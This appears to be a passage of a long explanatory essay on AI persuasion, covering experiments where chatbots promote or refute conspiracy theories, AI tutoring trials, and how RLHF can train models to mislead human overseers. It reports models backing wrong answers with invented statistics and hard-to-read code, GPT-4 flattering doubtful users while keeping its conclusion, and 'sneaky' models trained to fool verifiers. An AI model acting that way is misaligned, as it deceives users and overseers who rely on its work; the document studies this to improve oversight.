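|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o with its safeguards removed** | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| **GPT-4o as sold** | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| **GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments** | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| **Grok 4** | −18.5 | +20.9 |

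In most rows the model was about as good at spreading a theory as at refuting one. In the first experiment, people also found the model that misled them less adversarial than the one that refuted the theory, and rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already partly believed.

The earlier calculation compared *t*, the share of people who accept a claim when it is true, with *f*, the share who accept it when it is false. These experiments measured average changes in belief, so the comparison is rough, but for GPT-4o as sold, *t* and *f* are almost the same. Someone who forms a new belief in such a conversation should therefore trust that belief only about as much as she trusts the system. The instruction to argue accurately raised the ratio of *t* to *f* to about 2.4 (11.0 ÷ 4.6) because the model often ended up arguing against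 the theory it had been told to defend. Participants did not become better at noticing bad arguments.

The instruction restrains a model that would otherwise deceive people deliberately, but it can't help when the model is mistaken, because the model will then present the mistake as true.

The models sometimes deceived people without making false statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues checked the models' claims and separately analyzed the quarter of conversations in which those claims were most accurate. In these conversations, arguing for a theory still raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. A model can do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as the abstinence-only course and some screening leaflets do. Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 when arguing for a theory (41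 percent, against 89 and 82), but it raised belief the most.

But in the same experiments, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse. Arguing for the truth also produced more large shifts in belief. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. People were also much more willing to change what they would post on social media after hearing a theory refuted than after hearing it defended.

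### Many facts, some of them wrong

Politics is a harder test, because facts don't fully settle people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 issues. A conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word message written by the same model.

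The researchers tested which strategies made the models persuasive. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, party and initial opinion, added less than half a point on average. This is a good reason to doubt that AI's persuasiveness comes from personal profiles at present, although any conversation is tailored in a weaker sense, since the model replies to what the person has just written.

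As models made more checkable claims, they became more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, but tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation contained about six claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

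The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A better explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones. Whatever the reason, nobody can check 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation, whereas the clinician looking at a decision tree has only three numbers to check.

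In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained a month later, so a conversation can have a lasting effect on what people think. The experiment can't show whether people reasoned better afterwards, because it measured opinions and had no right answers to score their judgment against. The effect faded more than it did in conversations about conspiracy theories, perhaps because people keep hearing the other side of a political argument.

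### The next claim, without help

To find out whether any of this builds a skill, researchers have to see what people do with a claim the AI has never discussed with them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran their conversations within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when conspiracy theories were already spreading and there were few facts to rebut them with. The conversations still lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and did better than a list of the known facts.

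In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on evidence than models do with older theories. It more often urged people to wait until more was known, asked them what would change their minds, and pointed them to credible sources. People could use all of this advice again on their own, which makes it interesting for anyone who hopes to teach.

Some of these conversations may have made people less inclined to see a conspiracy in later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found on his property, and the researchers surveyed the same people again. Those who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would be hidden from most people. Soon after Kirk's death, a man attacked a church in Michigan with guns and fire, and the researchers planned in advance to test whether the Kirk conversations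 had made people less inclined to see a conspiracy there. They found no such effect, with a difference of half a point out of 100 among the 872 people who came back. Belief in conspiracy theories in general was about 3 points lower, which was only just statistically significant.

I give more weight to the planned test because the researchers had not registered the first study's analysis beforehand. Both follow-ups have the same weakness as the list of 15 theories, since people score better on them by becoming less suspicious, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

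Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, avoided this problem by mixing true and false items. They recruited 105 people, of whom 67 finished the study and passed its attention checks. Each person took part in three sessions over four weeks, and each session had the same three steps:

1. The participant judged four news items alone. An item was a headline with a picture, and two of the four were fabricated.
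2. She discussed the same four with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again.
3. She judged new items alone.

The chatbot combined GPT-4o with web search. Its instructions were to persuade the user of the right answer if she was wrong, and to reinforce her view if she was right.

Averaged over the three sessions, accuracy was 21.3 percentage points higher after a discussion than before it. Participants who began a conversation with a wrong answer changed their minds 81 percent of the time. But accuracy on the four new items in the last step of each session was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than at the start of the study, a drop of a little over half an item per person. Almost all of the drop came from people increasingly mistaking fabricated items for real ones.

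The second figure has attracted the most attention, but it is less certain because no control group judged the same number of items without a chatbot. People may have grown bored, or the later items may have been harder to judge. The unaided test also came at the end of a 40-minute session, when people were probably tired.

The first step of each session, before people talked to the chatbot, provides a partial check on whether four weeks of use had worn away their ability to spot fabricated news. If it had, accuracy in that step should have fallen as well. It fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues conclude that at least part of the later decline came from short-term dependence or fatigue. The experiment is therefore weak support for Brendan McCord's fear that judgment decays when people stop using it. It is better evidence that this kind of conversation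 teaches little, because the results show no sign of learning. Even that conclusion needs a control group, since accuracy might have fallen further without the chatbot.

Two features of the study's design help explain why people learned so little. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people rather than teach them. It was also always right, because before the study began the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it misjudged. Participants therefore had no mistakes to catch and did best in the discussions by agreeing with it. By week 4 they were agreeing more often than at the start. Many also felt they were learning, and over the month the comments of 18 of the 67 participants shifted from doubting the chatbot to crediting it with teaching them.

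Rani and colleagues sorted the chatbot's conversations by 21 strategies. Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy while the chatbot was there and higher accuracy afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). This is thin evidence that the questions helped people learn, because with 21 strategies, about one will look significant by luck. Guiding questions had a stronger correlation, 0.46, with how well people did before the chatbot said anything. That could mean that people were learning from one session to the next, or that the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

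### Systems built to teach

A school offers a better test, because the pupils are there to learn and will sit exams without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared students who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, students who used a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and students who practised without any technology. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes.

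KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, measured against the students who practised alone:

| | Practice problems solved, with AI help | Test afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain chatbot** | 48% more | 17% worse |
| **Chatbot that gave hints** | 127% more | No better |

The students who worked alone had the lowest practice scores but tied for first on the test, so the practice scores were a poor guide to how much students had learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI, even the high achievers, were also overly optimistic about how much they had learned.

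Unlike the study of news items, this trial had a control group, so its evidence of harm is much stronger. It also shows that harm is avoidable, since the students who got hints did as well as those who had none. But avoiding harm is a modest achievement for a tutor, given that these students solved more than twice as many practice problems and did no better a little later.

Two trials published in 2026 had conflicting results on whether AI tutors can do better. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, where teachers used the company's tutor in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which put the average pupil ahead of about 60 percent of those without the tutor. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, adds that the country's education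 ministry supported the trial. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the trial in advance.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen year groups practised mathematics on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and doesn't supply answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what other studies would predict for Khan Academy without the tutor.

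Nearly all the pupils tried the tutor at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A boost needs people's cooperation, and pupils could easily ignore this tutor. Oreopoulos and Low also describe a smaller experiment in the same district, in which some pupils had to use an AI tutor after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. In the terms used for boosts, it was a short-term boost but possibly not a long-term one.

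The two trials took place in very different schools, so we can't be sure why their results differ. Part of the reason is probably that teachers with lesson plans decided how the tutor was used in Sierra Leone, while twelve-year-olds in Tennessee decided for themselves in a chat window. Limits on when students can use a tutor may matter less than one would expect. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a tutor they could use only after reading on their own, or a tutor with no restrictions. Tutoring improved learning without reducing students' reading effort.

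### Correcting a belief and building judgment

In the conversations that changed beliefs most, the model found the facts, matched them to the person's reasons and set out the reply. Boissin and colleagues think the model is persuasive because it can do this work for people. This design is right for someone who wants to know whether one theory is true, but it gives them no practice in doing the work themselves.

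A system that teaches has to leave some of the work to the learner, but withholding the answer isn't enough. The chatbot in Turkey gave hints instead of answers, and its students learned no more than the others. Asking people to answer first isn't enough either, since everyone in the study of news items answered before the chatbot did.

Those participants never had to decide whether the chatbot was right. I suspect this is the most important thing missing, at least for people who will keep using AI systems. A clinic could train its staff on old cases with known diagnoses, tell them that some of the AI system's estimates are based on the wrong records, and ask them to identify those estimates. The staff would be practising the skill that protects them when the system is wrong. None of the experiments above tried this, so we don't yet know whether it works.

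Users can also learn habits that apply to any chatbot. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, worry about people who talk to the same system for weeks, become surer of their views and don't notice that they have stopped considering alternatives. They propose simple rules:

- Before starting, decide whether the system is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner.
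- Ask it for the strongest argument against the answer it has given.
- Treat rephrasing the same question again and again as a signal to stop.
- Before acting on anything important, wait a while and check one independent source.

These are boosts in the strict sense, because a person can use them alone and on any topic. They have not been tested together. Asking for counterarguments has a limit, because the same system supplies both sides. Checking an independent source matters more. In the experiments on spreading conspiracy theories, anyone who looked up two or three of the model's claims elsewhere would have had a good chance of finding a false one.

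The people in the original conspiracy experiments are hard to classify as either nudged or boosted. Suppose a man who thinks the moon landings were faked discusses his reasons with an AI system for eight minutes, is persuaded that they happened, and still believes so two months later. The system hasn't nudged him, because it changed his mind with evidence. As far as anyone has measured, it hasn't boosted him either, and he may be just as easily taken in by the next theory. He is more like someone who has lost an argument with a well-informed friend. People have long corrected one another this way, but behavioural scientists had little reason to name it, since governments wanted citizens to act differently or to become more competent.

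There is nothing wrong with correcting a single mistake, and most people don't want to study the history of spaceflight. But the man accepted his new, true belief from a source he couldn't check during the conversation, and a dishonest system could have given him a false one that felt the same. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the participants whom the researchers had misled believed their theories less than they had at the start. But the researchers corrected them straight away and knew exactly whom they had misled and about what, whereas nobody knows this when a widely used AI system gets something wrong.

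## When the person to be convinced is judging the AI's own work

When an AI system misleads an ordinary user, the harm is mostly limited to what that user then believes and does. If it misleads an overseer, a person whose evaluations of its work help its developers train, correct or approve it, her mistake also affects how the system treats everyone else.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a system's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Developers then adjust the system until its answers score well with the reward model. Training therefore rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are true.

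Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives 100 answers, and that an overseer approves 80 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. The system can win more approval by getting more answers right or by arguing more convincingly:

| | Right answers | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 60 | 48 | 8 | 56 |
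| **After getting better at the task** | 70 | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| **After getting better at persuading** | 60 | 54 | 28 | 82 |

Giving ten more right answers gets the AI six more approvals. Becoming more persuasive gets it 26 more, 20 of them for wrong answers. Training will therefore favour persuasion here, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Likewise, if a supplier counted an estimate as a success whenever a clinician accepted it, the supplier would be training its system to fill in her forms in advance.

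### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training does this. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, without telling either to mislead anyone.

For each reading question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

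The researchers trained the reading model in two separate ways. In one, the reward model imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. In the other, it learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The models got hardly any better at either task, but people's verdicts changed a good deal:

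| | Rise in approval, in points | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, reward from untimed judges** | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena** | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programming** | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people judging the trained model would have done better by tossing a coin.

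Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed its errors. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it backed wrong answers with selective quotations or invented statistics that people found convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so people had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program was clearer and passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

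The reading passages were about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument, and more time would probably have helped them. But quick judgments are common in practice. Wen and colleagues point out that companies train and advertise their models using ratings from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each.

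When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the training method itself was not at fault. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had been nearly perfect at spotting flaws that researchers planted deliberately, but did little better than chance on answers from the models rewarded for approval.

### Questioning the system, and reading its explanations

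An overseer who has doubts can ask the system to justify itself. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, the model produced more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it offered an even wider range of arguments.

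GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently. The study also can't show that training on approval caused the behaviour. It still gives reason not to treat the chance to ask questions as a safeguard, because the AI being judged also provides the answers.

A model that doesn't have to be truthful may even be better at persuading people. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found, across 11,780 judgments from 589 people, that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

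Honest explanations can mislead too, if people read them instead of checking the work. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking on people considering AI advice about nurses' shifts. When an explanation was added, they looked more at it and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. They liked the explanations, but having them didn't change how much advice they accepted.

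SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People caught 16.2 percent of an AI system's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5 percent when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The first version of the paper attributed the lower rate to persuasive explanations. A revised version reported that the differences in error detection between forms of help narrowly missed statistical significance, and concluded that no form of help works best for every task. The revised conclusion is safer to rely on, but it doesn't show that explanations reliably help people catch mistakes.

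Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust*, found that both a model's reasoning and the justifications it wrote afterwards made people more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments for and against the answer. Asking a system for the case against its own answer therefore seems more useful than asking it why the answer is right, even though the same system supplies both sides.

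### An AI rationale and 228 evaluators

The most realistic test of written rationales took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 real entries to MIT Solve's 2024 competition on health equity. The evaluators were 72 experts, such as the programme's staff and judges, and 156 students or recent graduates. They had about two and a half minutes to decide whether each entry should advance to the next round.

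Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI help, a recommendation from GPT-4 on each criterion, or the same recommendation with a written rationale. The evaluators were judging GPT-4's verdicts on other people's entries. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 entries, or 42 percent, while evaluators without AI help passed 68 percent.

The table shows how often evaluators reached the same decision as GPT-4. Those without AI never saw its recommendation, so their figures show how often they agreed with it by themselves:

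| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| **Reject, on a factual criterion** | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| **Reject, on a matter of judgment** | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made a difference only in the last row, where evaluators had no fact to check it against. It influenced experts as much as it did the others. Léonard Boussioux told the University of Washington's Foster School of Business, in *AI in the Driver's Seat*, that experts examined the suggestions more critically but usually ended up agreeing with them.

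To find out whether the added agreement with GPT-4 improved decisions, the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent panel of experts. According to the latest summary of the results, which the seminar network TECHNIS published for a talk in November 2026, recommendations alone improved decisions. Recommendations with a rationale did not, even though evaluators followed them more often. The rationales led evaluators to accept GPT-4's rejections, including rejections of many entries that the panel would have let through. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' term for what was lost, "productive overrides", in which a person rightly overrules the system.

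An earlier version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reported that across 3,002 decisions, AI recommendations beat unaided screening with or without a rationale, but that the rationale didn't improve decisions further. The two versions differ on whether a rationale cancels the benefit of the recommendation, but it didn't increase that benefit in either.

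The panel's verdict is an opinion, since nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how rationales influence people than of how good GPT-4's advice was. It also suggests the simple precaution of marking doubtful cases. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that gives each entry a probability of passing and sorts entries into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". The "To Review" category shows staff where their judgment is most needed, which they could not learn from a confidently worded paragraph about every entry.

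### Making the overseer better at her job

The evaluators in these experiments had little preparation. Lane and colleagues gave theirs a 12-minute introduction and a practice quiz on three old entries, and Wen and colleagues gave theirs some warm-up examples. This taught them the task and the software, but not how to recognise a persuasive mistake.

The team that studied the consultants recommends training employees to spot persuasion tactics and to check facts outside the chat. This training would be a sensible long-term boost, but the study didn't test it. A good test would mix right and wrong answers, as the clinic exercise with planted errors would, and measure separately how many of each the trained judges approve, because judges who had only grown more suspicious would reject more good work as well as more bad work.

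Training can also lead people to follow instructions without understanding them, which can look like skill. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) reports on software that worked out good decision strategies and turned them into written advice, which improved people's choices. It was unclear whether people had understood the strategies or had only followed instructions. The researchers thought pure obedience unlikely, because in one experiment they had presented the strategies as advice that people could ignore. The difference matters for overseers, because an overseer who follows an AI system's method without understanding it will repeat the method's errors.

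The overseer also has to want to see the AI's explanations. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders using an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or non-White borrowers, people were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A company that pays its overseers for how much work they approve could expect them to avoid explanations too.

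Developers can also make the work easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow. They repeated three steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
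3. Train a "sneaky" model to write incorrect solutions that fool the verifier.

Training on the sneaky model's misleading solutions made the verifier harder to fool, and the helpful model became more accurate. As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately but the sneaky model's less accurately, so the procedure also produced a model skilled at deceiving them.

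The important difference from Wen and colleagues' set-up is that the helpful model received no reward for a wrong answer that the checker accepted, so the developers had to know the right answers during training. That is easy for math exercises, and the hope is that the model's habit of writing clearly will carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

The overseer can sometimes learn concepts the system uses. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from the program's internal workings and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four got better at solving others of the same kind.

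Four players are too few to show how much such teaching helps in general, and strong players might improve a little with any practice on one type of position. But the study is direct evidence that a person can learn something from a system that plays better than any human teacher. The players were among the best in the world, and an ordinary club player would presumably have learned much less from the same positions.

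### A surprising truth with a checkable proof

In mathematics, the overseer has another option. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of statements, each either true or false, and a list of rules. Each rule names three conditions, such as "A is true", "B is false" and "C is true", and requires at least one of them to hold. The problem is to determine whether the statements can be made true or false in a way that satisfies every rule.

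Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts for n statements. With 30 statements that is about a billion, and each extra statement doubles it. Cleverer methods multiply the work by less than two for each extra statement, but the hypothesis was that on large puzzles this factor could never fall below some fixed number above one. The refutation shows that no such number exists. For any factor above one, even 1.001, some algorithm does better once the puzzles are large enough. The question of whether P equals NP, in effect whether 3-SAT has a truly fast algorithm, remains open.

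Most specialists had expected the opposite. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called it reasonable to conjecture that the known methods were close to the best possible, since over 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force. If an AI system had simply told an overseer in September 2026 that the hypothesis was false, she would have been right to doubt it. A fluent argument should not have reassured her, because a model can write one for either side.

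The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check that every step follows from earlier ones. How convincing the steps sound doesn't affect the check. Unlike training on human approval, training a model to produce proofs that pass this check therefore doesn't reward persuasion, and the overseer no longer needs to be as clever as the system.

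She still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. If the Lean version had counted every multiplication as a single step, however long the numbers, an algorithm could have hidden a vast amount of work in a few multiplications. A flawless proof would then have established something much less surprising than the headline result. Reading the definitions takes far less time than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

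The check confirms that the result is true but doesn't help anyone understand why. Fortnow adds that within days researchers posted simpler proofs that specialists could follow. Anthropic had also found a refutation, and it states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its models found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

Certification was enough for an overseer who only had to decide whether to accept the claim, but a researcher who wants to use it needs more. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, though the problems may still be hard. To find out which of them have faster algorithms, she has to understand how the new method works and try to adapt it. The simpler proofs are a boost because they help her do this, whereas the Lean file gives her little beyond an excellent reason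 to believe the claim.

### When there is no proof she can check

Most claims that overseers judge have no such proof. "This version of the system is safe to release" is a prediction about what the system will do in millions of conversations, and nobody knows how to state it precisely enough to prove in Lean. Tests can settle part of it, but the rest may depend on reasoning that the overseer couldn't follow even with months of teaching. She then has to trust the system's record or decline to accept the claim.

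The case for trusting the AI is that people already rely on expertise they lack. A clinician relies on laboratory machines she couldn't build, and her patients rely on her. Refusing a reliable adviser also means that true claims go unused. If the system is right with probability p, accepting its claim is worthwhile when the harm from a false claim, divided by the benefit from a true one, is less than p ÷ (1 − p). At 95 percent reliability, accepting is worthwhile if a false claim would do less than 19 times as much harm as a true one would do good.

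The hard part is knowing p. A record of n cases without an error rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above roughly 3 ÷ n, so 300 perfect answers are compatible with one mistake in every 100. If a mistake would do 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good, the overseer would need about 3,000 perfect answers, all on cases like the one in front of her.

A system's track record can look better than it is for two reasons. First, it may consist of overseers' verdicts. By that measure, the trained models in Wen and colleagues' experiments would appear to have improved by as much as 14 points when they had hardly improved at all. The record has to come from facts that emerge independently, such as the final diagnosis a patient's doctors reach days later without the system's help. Second, the cases people can check are usually the easier ones, or the ones where the system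 has nothing to gain from misleading them. Hertwig and Ryall's model explains why a self-interested adviser would behave well in exactly those cases.

A good record also makes people stop checking. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to oversee AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and each check takes five minutes, an overseer works for about 83 hours, on average, to find a single mistake. Airports face a similar problem, so they add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and show managers who is missing things. Developers could add known errors to an overseer's work for the same reasons.

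Withholding assent makes most sense when a mistake would be impossible to undo, as it might be after a dangerous system is released. It is a poor general rule, because delay can be dangerous too. If the AI claims that a planned release is unsafe and the overseer can't check the claim, waiting for proof before acting on it in effect approves the release. She should demand much less evidence for a warning that would delay the release by a week than for an assurance that could lead to an irreversible mistake.

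Only overseers have a further reason to withhold assent, which is that their verdicts help train the system. Suppose again that a system had announced in September 2026, without a proof, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. An overseer who marked the claim wrong would have helped train the system to repeat what experts already believed. One who marked it right because the system had a good record would have rewarded it for bold, unsupported claims. She could instead have kept the claim out of the training data and asked for a proof, and the system would have earned its reward in October.
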